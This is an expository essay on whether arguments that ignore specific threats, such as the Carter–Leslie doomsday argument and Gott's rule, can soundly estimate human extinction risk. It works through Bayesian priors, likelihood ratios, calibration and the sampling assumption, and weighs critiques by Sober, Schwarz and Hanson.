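# Can an argument that uses no facts about actual threats be a sound basis for estimating existential risk?

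## Estimating the risk of extinction without naming a threat

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Even a terrible world war falls outside this definition if the survivors could rebuild. Most estimates of existential risk begin with dangers such as asteroids, weapons, pathogens or machines. A few writers have instead tried to draw conclusions about extinction from how long humanity has lasted, or from how many people have lived so far. Critics object that an estimate deserves no trust if it would be the same in a world with no threats.

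Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are none. Probability here therefore means a degree of belief, or how strongly a person should expect an event given what they know. Bostrom's example is the first atomic explosion, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the knowledge available then left some probability of that outcome. An estimate can thus be reasonable even if it leaves out facts that nobody has. The dispute is mostly about whether an estimate can be reasonable if it leaves out facts that people do have, which is much less clear.

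### Direct and indirect estimates

Bostrom distinguished a "direct way" of estimating humanity's prospects from an "indirect way", and called the two complementary. In the direct way, an analyst lists the specific things that could go wrong, gives each a probability, and subtracts the total from one to get the chance of success. (The subtraction is exact only if no two of the disasters can both happen, but the error is slight when the probabilities are small.) Bostrom used "success" to mean reaching a world of technologically enhanced "posthuman" beings, which requires more than survival, but the same procedure works for extinction.

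Some entries on such a list are based on physical evidence. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across strikes Earth about once every 500,000 years. Other entries have no past record to base an estimate on. An analyst estimating the risk from self-replicating microscopic machines, for instance, would have to guess how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against them than to build the machines.

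In the magazine article *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) informally estimated the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%. He considered nuclear war, engineered diseases, the loss of the ozone layer, runaway greenhouse warming and several stranger possibilities. He called the figure a "guesstimate" but insisted that it was not baseless.

A list of dangers can also be incomplete. Bostrom included "something unforeseen" in each of his categories of disaster, and an analyst who estimates risk the direct way has to give it a probability with no specific threat to examine.

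The indirect approach starts from what Bostrom calls "general features of the world in which we live" rather than from a list of threats. He values it because it requires few guesses about the details of future technology and society. One such feature is the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial civilisations, which might mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves. Another is the position of people alive today within the whole of human history, which is the starting point of the doomsday argument. Bostrom includes that argument in his survey, though he thinks it is a mistake to apply it to the actual human case. He thinks it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, a subjective judgement based on both direct and indirect considerations.

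Philosophers call a claim a priori when a person can justify it without experience of the world. Here the term applies more loosely to any argument about extinction whose premises include no facts about particular threats. Such an argument may still use humanity's age or numbers.

### Priors, likelihood ratios and posteriors

The arguments rely on one piece of probability theory. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (2007) illustrates it in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* with an example adapted from Leslie. One urn holds ten balls, numbered from 1 to 10, and another holds a thousand, numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random, without knowing which it is, then draws a ball at random and gets number 7.

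The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability a person gives it before taking a piece of evidence into account. In this case it is 50% for each urn, or odds of 1 to 1. The chance of drawing number 7 is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other: here, 100. The posterior probability is the probability that the person should hold once the evidence is in. Bayes' theorem connects the three. For two hypotheses *H*₁ and *H*₂ and an observation *O*,

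$$\frac{P(H_1\mid O)}{P(H_2\mid O)}=\frac{P(O\mid H_1)}{P(O\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. After the draw, the odds are 100 to 1 that the urn is the small one, a probability of about 99%.

The prior matters as much as the draw. Suppose the person had picked from a warehouse of a thousand urns, only one of them small. The prior odds of having the small urn are then 1 to 999. Drawing ball number 7 still favors the small urn by a likelihood ratio of 100, so the posterior odds are 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%. The evidence is as strong as before, but the urn is probably not the small one. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes the same point in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* with the example of noises in an attic. Gremlins bowling up there would be certain to make noise, so the gremlin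 hypothesis fits the evidence perfectly, but few people would call it probable.

### The birth-rank argument and Gott's rule

A person's birth rank is their place in the sequence of all humans ever born, which is near 60 billion for people alive at the start of this century. The main premise of the birth-rank argument, also known as the Carter–Leslie doomsday argument, is that people may treat their own rank as a random draw from the ranks of all humans who will ever live. A rank near 60 billion would be unusually low if many trillions of people were still to come, but ordinary if humanity were to end soon. The conclusion is that the rank favours a short future, much as ball number 7 favours the small urn, and that everyone should raise the probability they previously gave to early extinction. According to Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, the cosmologist Brandon Carter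 conceived the argument in the early 1980s. Leslie first set it out in print in May 1989, expanding on lectures by Carter that had remained largely unpublished, according to Kopf, Krtous and Page (1994).

Gott's rule uses a thing's age to estimate how much longer it will last, and it applies to almost anything. It assumes that the moment at which someone observes the thing is not special, so the observer can treat that moment as a random draw from the whole period in which the thing can be observed. It follows that something of age *t* has a probability of 1/(1+*Y*) of lasting at least *Y* times *t* longer. With *Y* = 1, it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. It also has a 95% chance of lasting for a further 1/39 to 39 times its present age. Gott recounts in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he thought of the idea in 1969 beside the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old.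 He gave the Wall an even chance of standing for another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down after 20. He published the method in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). For *Homo sapiens*, at 200,000 years old, the 95% range is 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

Writers often call both arguments the "doomsday argument". Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, credits it jointly to Carter, Leslie, Gott and the physicist Holger Nielsen. Both arguments make the sampling assumption that one's own position can count as a random draw from a set of times or people. Gott's rule gives a probability directly, whereas the birth-rank argument changes a probability that someone already holds.

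The results can also differ widely. Gott's rule, applied to humanity's age in years, puts the chance of extinction within the next 500 years at about one in 400. Leslie applied the birth-rank argument to his 5% and arrived at 40% for the same period. Much of the gap arises because the first method counts years and the second counts births. Five centuries add little to 200,000 years, but Leslie estimated that about one in ten of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so five more centuries at present numbers would add a great many births to the total.

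Gott's method gives very different results depending on the unit used to measure humanity's age. In the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom uses births instead of years. If the population levelled off at 12 billion and people lived for about 80 years, the method would then give a 75% chance of humanity ending within 1,200 years. Using years gives about 0.6% for the same period.

### Three meanings of "does not depend on empirical facts"

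People who complain that these arguments ignore the facts can mean any of three things, and the strength of the complaint depends on which one they mean.

A strictly a priori argument, with no empirical premise, might give humanity a one-half chance of surviving the next century because it will either survive or not. This is a bad argument. The same reasoning gives a half for surviving the next week and a half for surviving the next million years, and both can be right only if all the danger falls within the week. Neither Gott nor Leslie argues this way. Gott's limits on how long our species will last depend on its age, about 200,000 years, which we know from evidence about the past. Every limit would be ten times as large for a species ten times as old. The abstract of his 1993 paper can give the impression that he needs no such evidence, because it offers limits "making only the assumption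 that you are a random intelligent observer".

Gott's rule uses one fact about a thing's age or number, and none about threats to it. He writes in *A grim reckoning* that he had "no special knowledge of East-West relations" when he made his prediction about the Berlin Wall, and he would have reached the same range if relations had been much better or much worse. But he says a wedding guest should not apply the rule to the marriage, because the guest is there to see its beginning. So a user of the rule needs enough background knowledge to tell whether the moment of observation is special, but does not need to know what might end the thing.

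Bostrom's chapter gives an example in which ignoring facts about a threat leads to a bad estimate. A member of a terrorist group knows that the group is about to destroy Stonehenge. The plans are complete, the explosives are in the truck, and the others will pick this person up tonight. Gott's rule, applied to the monument's age, gives it an excellent chance of lasting another year, but the terrorist obviously should not believe that. Gott accepts that estimates which use more data may be more accurate. He recommends his own where such data do not exist, as he thinks is the case for intelligent species. Bostrom answers that people have plenty of other information about humanity's future, so humanity does not meet Gott's condition. The two hardly differ over Stonehenge, but they disagree about whether what people know about the dangers to humanity is good enough to replace an estimate based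 on age alone.

Leslie uses facts about threats only to set the prior for the birth-rank argument. His survey of nuclear weapons, diseases and other dangers gave him a prior of 5%, which the argument then raised to 40%. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 13. With the same ratio, a reader who found these dangers less worrying and started from 1% would reach about 11%. Threats affect the final figure only through the prior, because the likelihood ratio depends on how many people would live under each hypothesis, not on what would kill them. Bostrom's chapter compares a total of 200 billion humans with a total of 200 trillion. The likelihood ratio in that case is 1,000, which raises a prior of 5% for the smaller total to about 98%.

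Some presentations of the birth-rank argument include no survey of dangers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who finds the usual formulations problematic, describes one that compares two hypotheses, 100 billion humans in all or 100 trillion, and gives them roughly equal priors. If those priors are set without considering the world's dangers, the argument relies only on birth rank and gives the same answer in a dangerous world as in a safe one. It would give different answers if the priors depended on the threats, so it matters which version a critic has in mind.

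None of the well-known arguments is strictly a priori. Sober finds that Gott and Leslie do hold the sampling assumption on a priori grounds, but he thinks they are wrong to do so. In his view, each version of the assumption is an empirical claim because it has consequences that observation can check. Gott's version, for example, implies that an older species alive today will probably outlast a younger one, and biologists can look for such a pattern in the record of extinctions.

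### The unchanged-estimate objection

The blog post *suspicious arguments regarding cow counting* attributes much of the distrust of the birth-rank argument to the fact that it always moves people towards expecting a shorter future, whatever they believed before. The post defends the argument on this point, but the suspicion has a more general form, the unchanged-estimate objection. This objection is that a sound estimate of extinction risk should be higher in a world with observable threats than in one without them, so nobody should trust an argument that gives the same estimate in both.

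Do these arguments use no facts about actual threats, given that Leslie took his prior from a survey of threats? If some do not, can their estimates still be sensible for people who know little about the threats? And what check could settle that, when human extinction has never happened?

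## Imagined worlds with and without threats

Suppose two worlds have had the same human history. In each, the species is 200,000 years old, some 60 billion people have lived, and every living person has a counterpart in the other world with the same birth rank. The first world contains nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and asteroids that could hit the Earth. The second has none of these, nor any other danger its inhabitants can find. Most people would think humanity's prospects are much worse in the first world. An argument that uses only humanity's age, or only birth rank, gives the same result for both.

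Mark Greenberg made a similar objection to Leslie's argument in *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a book review in the London Review of Books. He wrote that the argument does not rely on "evidence in the ordinary sense" or on anything peculiar to the present, and that it would lead to the same conclusion at any point in human history. Greenberg varied the date, while the two-world comparison varies the dangers, but the worry is the same. A doctor who gave every patient the same prognosis without examining anyone would be giving an opinion about patients in general, which is of little use to a patient with symptoms.

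### The same shift from different priors

The complaint is only partly right about the birth-rank argument. In the earlier comparison between a total of 200 billion humans and a total of 200 trillion, the likelihood ratio is 1,000 in both worlds, but the priors differ. People in the dangerous world might reasonably give the smaller total a probability of 10%, while people in the safe world might give it one in a million, to allow for dangers they have failed to notice.

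A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 9, or a probability of 99.1%. The same multiplication raises a prior of one in a million to about one in a thousand.

| Prior probability of the smaller total | Posterior probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% |
| One in a million | about 0.1% |
| Zero | zero |

The shift is the same factor of a thousand in every row, but the resulting estimates differ. People in the dangerous world end up almost certain that humanity's future will be short, while people in the safe world still think this very unlikely. Anyone who starts out certain that humanity cannot end early stays certain, because multiplying a zero chance by a thousand still gives zero.

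In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom holds that the prior can legitimately come only from an empirical assessment of the threats, including a guess about dangers that nobody has yet imagined. People who accept the birth-rank argument should therefore start from the same prior as people who reject it. Bostrom concludes in his *FAQ* on the subject that someone who thinks nuclear war, germ warfare, runaway greenhouse warming and other threats are all extremely unlikely to wipe out humanity can accept the argument and still be fairly confident that the species will last a long time.

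A critic could answer that the estimate still varies too little. Suppose that the people in the dangerous world disarm, and their prior falls from 10% to 1%. Their posterior falls only from 99.1% to 91.0%, even though nine-tenths of the danger is gone. Their chance of a long future does rise tenfold, from 0.9% to 9%, but the prior has to be below about one in 100,000 before the posterior drops under 1%. This is because the likelihood ratio is so large. A critic who finds these results absurd should dispute the ratio, because the argument has already taken the threats into account.

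An example in Schwarz's *Reasoning about doom* shows why this distinction matters. Humans have built a device that will kill everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and will secure humanity's survival across several planets for millions of years if it is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit. Everyone knows exactly what the threat is, and a prior of one half seems right. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the birth-rank argument raises the probability of an even digit to 99.9%. This conclusion seems unreasonable to Schwarz, and many readers will agree. But the unchanged-estimate objection cannot explain what has gone wrong, since the estimate depends on the facts about the device.

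Gott's rule is much more exposed to this objection because it has no step for entering what a user knows about weapons or diseases. The physicist Carlton Caves has proved that Gott's derivation ignores the prior. The rule gives humanity the same 95% range in the dangerous world as in the safe one, and dismantling every weapon in the dangerous world would not change it. Bostrom's *FAQ* concedes that a doomsday argument without an empirical prior leads to the "absurd conclusion" that nothing people do can improve the odds, and it criticizes Gott's version for omitting the prior.

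Birth figures for 1965 and 2005 allow a real comparison close to the two-world one. The forum post *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* applies a rule like Gott's to births, so that humanity has an even chance of ending before the number of future births matches the number of past births. For 1965, it assumes 60 billion past births and 120 million new ones a year, growing at 2% annually, which gives an even chance of extinction by 2085. For 2005, it assumes 114 billion past births and a steady 137 million a year, which moves the date to 2835. Most of the change comes from slower population growth, since using the newer count of past births would move the 1965 date only to 2112.

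The post remarks that the near date suits the mood of the 1960s, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, but the calculation doesn't take missiles into account. Anyone who did the same calculation in 1965 in a world with the same birth rate but no missiles would also have arrived at 2085.

### A push that always goes the same way

A critic may accept that the birth-rank estimate varies with the threats and still distrust the argument's constant push towards an early end.

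Probability theory gives some support to this distrust. Let *H* be a hypothesis and *E* a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not-}E)\,P(\text{not-}E)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. So the posterior a person should expect, on average, equals the prior. If someone knew that tomorrow's evidence would on average raise their estimate, they would already have reason to raise it today.

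Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation of this rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of witchcraft, but they also took a virtuous life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in a prisoner as signs of guilt. If virtue were evidence of witchcraft, wickedness would have to be evidence against it.

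The rule limits only the average change, so an analyst may still be able to predict the direction. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case of repeated trials that can each succeed or fail. One hypothesis is that the chance of success is exactly one half, and the other is that it could be anything from zero to one, with every value equally likely. An analyst who starts with even odds and then sees five successes in a row should give the second hypothesis a probability of about 0.84. The sixth trial then has an 80% chance of success, which would raise that probability by about 0.06, and a 20% chance of failure, which would lower it by about 0.24. A rise is more likely, but the possible fall is large enough to cancel it on average.

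Many ordinary forecasts behave this way. Someone who puts the chance of a war this year at 10% should expect to lower that figure a little on most days as the year runs out. The small chance of a jump to 100% offsets these reductions.

The birth-rank argument can meet this standard too. Suppose a person accepts the sampling assumption, gives a 10% prior to a total of 200 billion people and 90% to a total of 200 trillion, and does not yet know their own rank. If the total is 200 billion, their rank must be among the first 200 billion. If it is 200 trillion, the chance of a rank that early is one in a thousand. The person should therefore expect an early rank with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10.1%. An early rank would raise their estimate for the smaller total from 10% to about 99.1%, and any later rank would lower it to zero. The average of these two estimates, weighted by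 the probability of each rank, is the original 10%.

Greenberg argued in the London Review of Books that people living at any date would reason in the same way, so no observation could lower the probability of doom, and therefore the fact that we are alive now cannot raise it. The calculation above shows how to answer this objection. Leslie's labels "doom soon" and "doom delayed" change their meaning with the date of the person who uses them, so Bostrom recommends replacing them with fixed totals. Someone with a birth rank of 300 billion would then know that the total was not 200 billion, and the evidence would count against the shorter future.

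However, everyone alive already knows their rank. Leslie knew which century he was living in when he estimated the risk of extinction at 5%. Everyone who meets the argument already has such an estimate, made knowing that humanity has got this far. Applying the argument raises that estimate, and no alternative result could have lowered it. For these people, the increase is predictable on average as well as in direction, so it cannot be the effect of new evidence on a sound prior.

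Katja Grace, who wrote the blog post about counting cows, accepts that the push is predictable but denies that this is a fault. In her story, a farmer lines up his cows, measures the line, and takes its length in inches, a thousand, as the number of cows. A neighbour points out that the average cow is about five feet long, so the farmer should divide his figure by 60, which gives about 17 cows. The farmer refuses because dividing would reduce his figure however many cows he had. He should accept the correction anyway, because his method gives figures that are too high and any correction must lower them.

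The expected rises and falls in an estimate must balance when the changes come from evidence, but the neighbour offers the farmer a correction to his method. Metodiev and colleagues allow for such corrections. They write that if merely thinking through the possible results gives someone a reason to change their prior, the original model must have been faulty or incomplete. Supporters of the birth-rank argument say the same of the ordinary way of estimating extinction risk. Bostrom writes that if the argument is sound, "we have systematically underestimated the risk of doom soon".

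Grace's reply therefore answers one objection to the argument but gives no reason to accept it. The neighbour can hold the tape against a cow and the farmer can count heads, but nobody has a comparable way to check estimates of human extinction. Grace also uses the same defence for the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist and so pushes estimates the opposite way, towards larger populations. Because the defence works equally well for both corrections, it cannot show which one is needed.

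### Whether the ordinary method is biased

*Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (Robin Hanson, 1998) describes the ordinary method. Suppose that humanity will end when its population reaches 10^*d* people, and that before looking at any data someone thinks every value of *d* between 0 and 20 equally likely. Today's population is about 10^10, which the ordinary method uses only to rule out values of *d* below 10. The remaining values stay equally likely, so the median forecast is that the population will grow 100,000-fold before the end. Supporters of the birth-rank argument think the person should also shift weight towards the lower remaining values.

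To justify the extra step, they ask people to imagine having amnesia about their place in history and then learning that they live early. Hanson replies that a person with amnesia already has some information. He imagines a touring musician who wakes up in a hotel room with amnesia. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but those who do spend three times as many days in hotels as the others. Half of all musicians' hotel days therefore belong to people with lasting careers, so waking up in a hotel should raise his estimate of his own chances from a quarter to a half. Hanson thinks a person who did not know their place in history should likewise be more hopeful about humanity than the usual prior suggests, and learning that they live early would only cancel the extra hope.

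He also tests the charge of bias on four miniature universes. Each has 20 slots, one for each combination of four places and five times, and each slot holds a dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. In the first universe, humans never evolve. The second has one human and the third has three, and in both the species then goes extinct. The fourth has three humans followed by four posthumans. All four universes start out equally likely. An observer then finds that a particular slot contains a human, which is true in every universe except the first.

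The ordinary method leaves three possibilities with a probability of one-third each, so the chance of being in the universe where humans die out quickly is one in three. Supporters of the birth-rank argument first divide each universe's probability equally among its humans and posthumans. The person in the chosen slot then has a weight of 1 in the universe with one member, 1/3 in the universe with three and 1/7 in the universe with seven. This raises the chance of early extinction to 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/7), or about 68%. (Hanson prints 72%, but his own fractions give the lower figure.)

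Hanson then spreads the probability evenly over all 80 slots, including those holding rocks and monkeys, because the atoms in any slot could have formed something else. The chance of early extinction returns to one in three. On his view, the ordinary method seems biased only if one chooses to divide a universe's probability among intelligent beings. He admits that his alternative has problems with infinite universes and with universes that differ in their number of slots, in which case he would return to the ordinary method.

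Hanson's toy universes show that the bias appears only if a person accepts something like the sampling assumption, so the dispute over the predictable push is about whether to accept that assumption. They do not prove that the ordinary method is free of bias.

### Nozick's sensitivity condition

The two-world comparison resembles a test for knowledge that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his account, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it, by the same method, had it been false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. Someone can learn from a working thermometer that a room is at 20 degrees, because the reading would have been different in a colder room. They can't learn this from a thermometer stuck at 20, even when the room is at 20 degrees. A critic could say that Gott's rule is like the stuck thermometer,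 because it gives the same estimate in both worlds.

Sensitivity is too strict as a general requirement, though. Ernest Sosa gives a well-known counterexample in *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999). A person high up in an apartment building drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and, a few moments later, believes it is in the basement. They would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, because they cannot see into the chute. Yet if bags almost never snag, most people would agree that the person knows where the bag is. The belief is well founded because it would rarely be false in circumstances like these.

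In other cases the condition is too weak. The number 221 is 13 times 17, so the belief that it is not prime could not have been false. On the standard reading, any such belief passes the test automatically, even if the person tossed a coin to decide what to believe.

Necessary truths also help show which parts of an argument should stay the same from world to world. If the prior is 10% and the likelihood ratio is 1,000, the posterior is 99.1%. This arithmetic would be the same in a world without asteroids, and nobody distrusts it for that reason. The objection has to be about the estimate someone reaches by putting a particular prior into the arithmetic.

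Nozick's condition applies only loosely even to estimates, because it concerns beliefs that are true or false. A 10% estimate of the chance of extinction is not false merely because the world turns out to have no threats. It may have been the right degree of belief for someone who could not have known that. Sosa's example suggests that the critic would do better to ask how well the same estimate would do across all the worlds a person might be in, given what they know.

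### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasters judge probabilities partly by their calibration and discrimination. A set of forecasts has good calibration if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. It has good discrimination if it gives different probabilities to cases that differ in risk.

In a large collection of imagined worlds, half have a 20% risk of human extinction per century and the other half have a 0.1% risk. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart gives every world the average, 10.05%. Over a century, humans go extinct in about 10.05% of the worlds, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Yet the estimate is about half the true risk in every dangerous world and about a hundred times the true risk in every safe one.

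The Brier score measures the cost of such errors. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The expected score of the forecaster who always says 10.05% is

$$0.1005\times 0.8995\approx 0.0904$$

A second forecaster can tell the two kinds of world apart and gives each its true risk. The expected score is then

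$$\tfrac12(0.2\times 0.8)+\tfrac12(0.001\times 0.999)\approx 0.0805$$

Most of the score reflects chance that neither forecaster can predict, since someone who knows that the risk is 20% still does not know whether extinction will happen. The difference of about 0.0099 between their scores is how much telling the worlds apart improves the score, and it equals the variance of the true risk across the collection.

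An unchanged estimate can also be poorly calibrated. Gott's rule gives a species 200,000 years old a risk of about 0.05% for the next century. That is far below the average risk in this collection, and it raises the expected Brier score to about 0.1004. The forecaster who always said 10.05% did better only because that happened to be the average risk. To choose a well-calibrated constant estimate, a forecaster has to know the average or have good grounds for assuming it.

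Defenders of the doomsday arguments often appeal to another kind of calibration, the share of people who would guess correctly. Critics ask whether a Cro-Magnon could have used the argument, and Bostrom agrees that he could have and that it would have misled him. But if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans who will ever live, nine in ten will be right. Two critics, Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, give the example of a population that dies out after 1,000 members, each of whom guesses that the total will be no more than twice their own birth rank. Of these guesses, 501 are right and 499 are wrong, which Korb and Oliver call a lousy record. Bostrom answers that the members chose the boldest guess they would accept at even odds, so they should have expected about half to be right. If they had guessed no more than three times their rank, 667 would have been right.

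These success rates come from counting, so they are the same whether a war, a disease or a slow decline in births ended the population. Nine-tenths of the members of any population come after its first tenth, whether their world is dangerous or safe. The guarantee of calibration therefore does not help with discrimination, which here means telling dangerous worlds from safe ones. Bostrom does not claim that it does, and he points out that people can improve on these guesses by adding what they know about the dangers.

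### When one estimate for both worlds is reasonable

A person who cannot tell which kind of world they are in can do no better than estimate the average risk across both kinds. Their estimate should be the same in either kind, because by supposition they have the same evidence in both. Giving a higher estimate in the dangerous world would require them to respond to facts they do not have. Sosa's resident is in a similar position after dropping the bag.

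A reader's comment below *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity* describes an observer of this sort, an alien in the Andromeda galaxy. The alien knows that 60 billion humans have lived so far, that perhaps another 60 billion will follow, and that the current population is 10 billion, with a lifespan of about 80 years. At that rate, the remaining births would take 480 years. The commenter considers this the correct calculation for the alien, who would not take the answer very seriously and would expect it to change abruptly with any further news from Earth. People on Earth already know about nuclear weapons, which shorten the expected future, and antibiotics, which lengthen it. In the commenter's view, a human who ignores this knowledge is calculating the probability for an observer in a different situation.

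The underlying rule, which philosophers call the principle of total evidence, is that people should base a probability on everything relevant they know. A commenter on Schwarz's post illustrates it with a penguin named Tweety. Most birds fly, so someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird should expect her to fly, but someone who also knows she is a penguin should not. Schwarz agrees that his main complaint about the usual doomsday argument is that it breaks this rule. He also concedes that people's further information about humanity is hard to combine.

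That difficulty does not justify leaving the information out, since even a crude inspection improves the forecast. Suppose the forecaster can inspect each world in the collection and correctly classifies it as dangerous or safe 80% of the time. The right estimate is then about 16% for a world classified as dangerous and about 4% for one classified as safe. The expected Brier score falls from 0.0904 to about 0.0868, roughly a third of the improvement that perfect classification would give.

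Better information also leads to better decisions. Suppose extinction would be a loss of 100 units, and a programme that removes the risk for a century costs 5 units. Someone who assumes a 10.05% risk everywhere should buy the programme in every world, for 5 units each time. Someone who can tell the worlds apart buys it only in the dangerous ones and accepts an expected loss of 0.1 units in the safe ones, for an average of 2.55. The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the general result that people who can get free evidence before choosing never expect to do worse than if they chose at once.

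Someone who has looked for threats may keep their old estimate only if what they found was equally probable in worlds with threats and worlds without them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the posterior equals the prior. Thousands of nuclear warheads are not equally probable in both kinds of world, so finding them should change the estimate.

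## The birth-rank argument and its sampling assumption

Supporters of the birth-rank argument likewise treat an early birth rank as evidence that few humans will ever live, because they think a person is more likely to have an early rank if that is true. This reasoning is clearly correct for numbered balls in an urn, but the argument's conclusion depends on the assumption that it also applies to people and their places in history.

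### From a birth rank to a probability

Let *N* be the number of humans who will ever live, and *r* the birth rank of the person doing the reasoning. Before considering *r*, the person gives each possible total a prior probability *P*(*N*). If their rank is like a random draw from all *N* ranks, then each rank has probability 1/*N*:

$$P(r\mid N)=\begin{cases}1/N & \text{if } N\ge r\\ 0 & \text{if } N<r\end{cases}$$

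Bayes' theorem then gives, for every total of at least *r*,

$$P(N\mid r)=\frac{P(N)/N}{\sum_{M\ge r}P(M)/M}$$

The person rules out every total below their own rank, divides the prior probability of each remaining total by its size, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The posterior probability of each remaining total *N* is therefore proportional to *P*(*N*)/*N*, so the odds of 200 billion against 200 trillion rise by a factor of 1,000.

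Nobody disputes Bayes' theorem or the rescaling, which are mathematics. Nobody disputes ruling out totals smaller than a person's own rank either, since someone with a rank of 60 billion knows that at least 60 billion people have lived. The prior *P*(*N*) comes from evidence about threats and about humanity's chances of spreading. Only the division by *N* comes from the sampling assumption. Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *The Doomsday Argument*, where he warns readers not to mistake the calculation for the argument. The calculation only derives a prediction from assumptions that the argument has to justify.

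Sober points out that the history of population growth does not affect the likelihoods. Leslie stresses that a large share of all humans are alive today, but the factor would still be 1,000 if births had come at a steady rate for 200,000 years. Growth does matter for converting a number of future births into a number of years.

### Priors over all the possible totals

The version of the argument that gives equal priors to totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion leaves out every other total. Schwarz considers this omission its most obvious problem and instead starts with a prior in which every total from 1 to 10^100 is equally probable. Dividing by *N* still gives each total a higher posterior than a total a thousand times larger, but there are far more large totals than small ones. A total of exactly 100 billion is about as probable as a total within 500 of 100 trillion, and Schwarz doubts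 that this should disturb anyone.

Schwarz's prior leads to a very hopeful result. For someone with a birth rank of 50 billion, it gives only about a 4% chance that fewer than 100 trillion humans will ever live, and about a 0.3% chance that more than half of all humans have already lived.

Now suppose that the person gives equal prior probability to each power of ten instead of each number, so that a total between 10^11 and 10^12 is as probable as one between 10^50 and 10^51. Dividing by *N* as before now gives a chance of about 99.95% that the total will be under 100 trillion, and a chance of 50% that more than half of all humans have already lived. The two calculations use the same sampling assumption and birth rank, and differ only in the prior. Both priors seem to express complete ignorance, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

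People do have some evidence about how many humans will ever live. Schwarz compares humanity to a population of bacteria that has doubled every hour for several days. Anyone who knew only this would expect more growth, and the growth of the human population likewise favours futures with many more people. But people also know that exponential growth can't go on for long, and Schwarz finds it hard to say what the evidence supports overall.

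Schwarz's objections refute the figure of 99.9% that comes from comparing only two totals, but not the shift towards early doom. Olum, who rejects the argument, thinks a sensible prior has two humps: humanity has some chance of destroying itself fairly soon, and if it doesn't, it will probably colonise the galaxy and last a very long time. That prior is much closer to a simple choice between early and late doom than to Schwarz's even spread over all numbers. Dividing by *N* will enormously enlarge even a small hump at the near end. In Schwarz's example of a device that depends on an unmeasured digit, equal priors are reasonable but the conclusion still looks wrong, so the fault in that case must lie with the sampling assumption.

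### Whether a random draw needs a chance process

Sober's main objection is that no process assigns people to times. He thinks urn models are appropriate only where a chance process produces the result, as with a coin that has some tendency to land heads. Nothing has a tendency to place a given person in the twentieth century rather than the fourth.

Leslie had already considered this objection, phrased as the remark that no deity pulls souls from an urn and puts them into bodies. He replied with two examples. In the first, Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, but Jim has had twenty accidents and Mike none. To judge whether they are equally good drivers, Leslie imagines drawing from an urn that holds one ball for each man, replacing the ball after each draw. Jim's ball would come up twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts. In the second, an arrow hits someone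 who is walking around a small island. If this was only bad luck, it was roughly as if someone had made a slip of paper for every square foot of the island and drawn the one with the victim's name on it.

Sober answers that both examples contain a chance process. Each driver has some tendency to crash, and the archer either aims or shoots at random. The urn models these tendencies. He seems to be right, so although Leslie's examples show that an urn model doesn't need a literal urn, they don't show that it can work without a chance process.

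Bostrom has a better reply, which is that the assumption is a rule for reasoning and doesn't describe a process. The rule is that all observers should reason as if they were a random sample from the set of all observers. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, quotes his remark that such probabilities are "not physical chances but subjective credences", meaning degrees of belief. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend this reading with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show hides a prize behind one of three doors. A contestant can give each door a probability of one third without believing that anyone chose the prize's door at random. Schwarz's unmeasured digit is a clearer case, because a probability of one half for an even digit still seems right although no one placed the digit.

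If probability is a degree of belief, Sober's requirement is too strict. But this only shows that the sampling assumption is allowed. A rule for assigning belief still needs a reason, and "spread your belief evenly" isn't enough, since Gott spreads his evenly over years and Leslie over births. Sober notes that the two agree only if births occur at a constant rate throughout human history.

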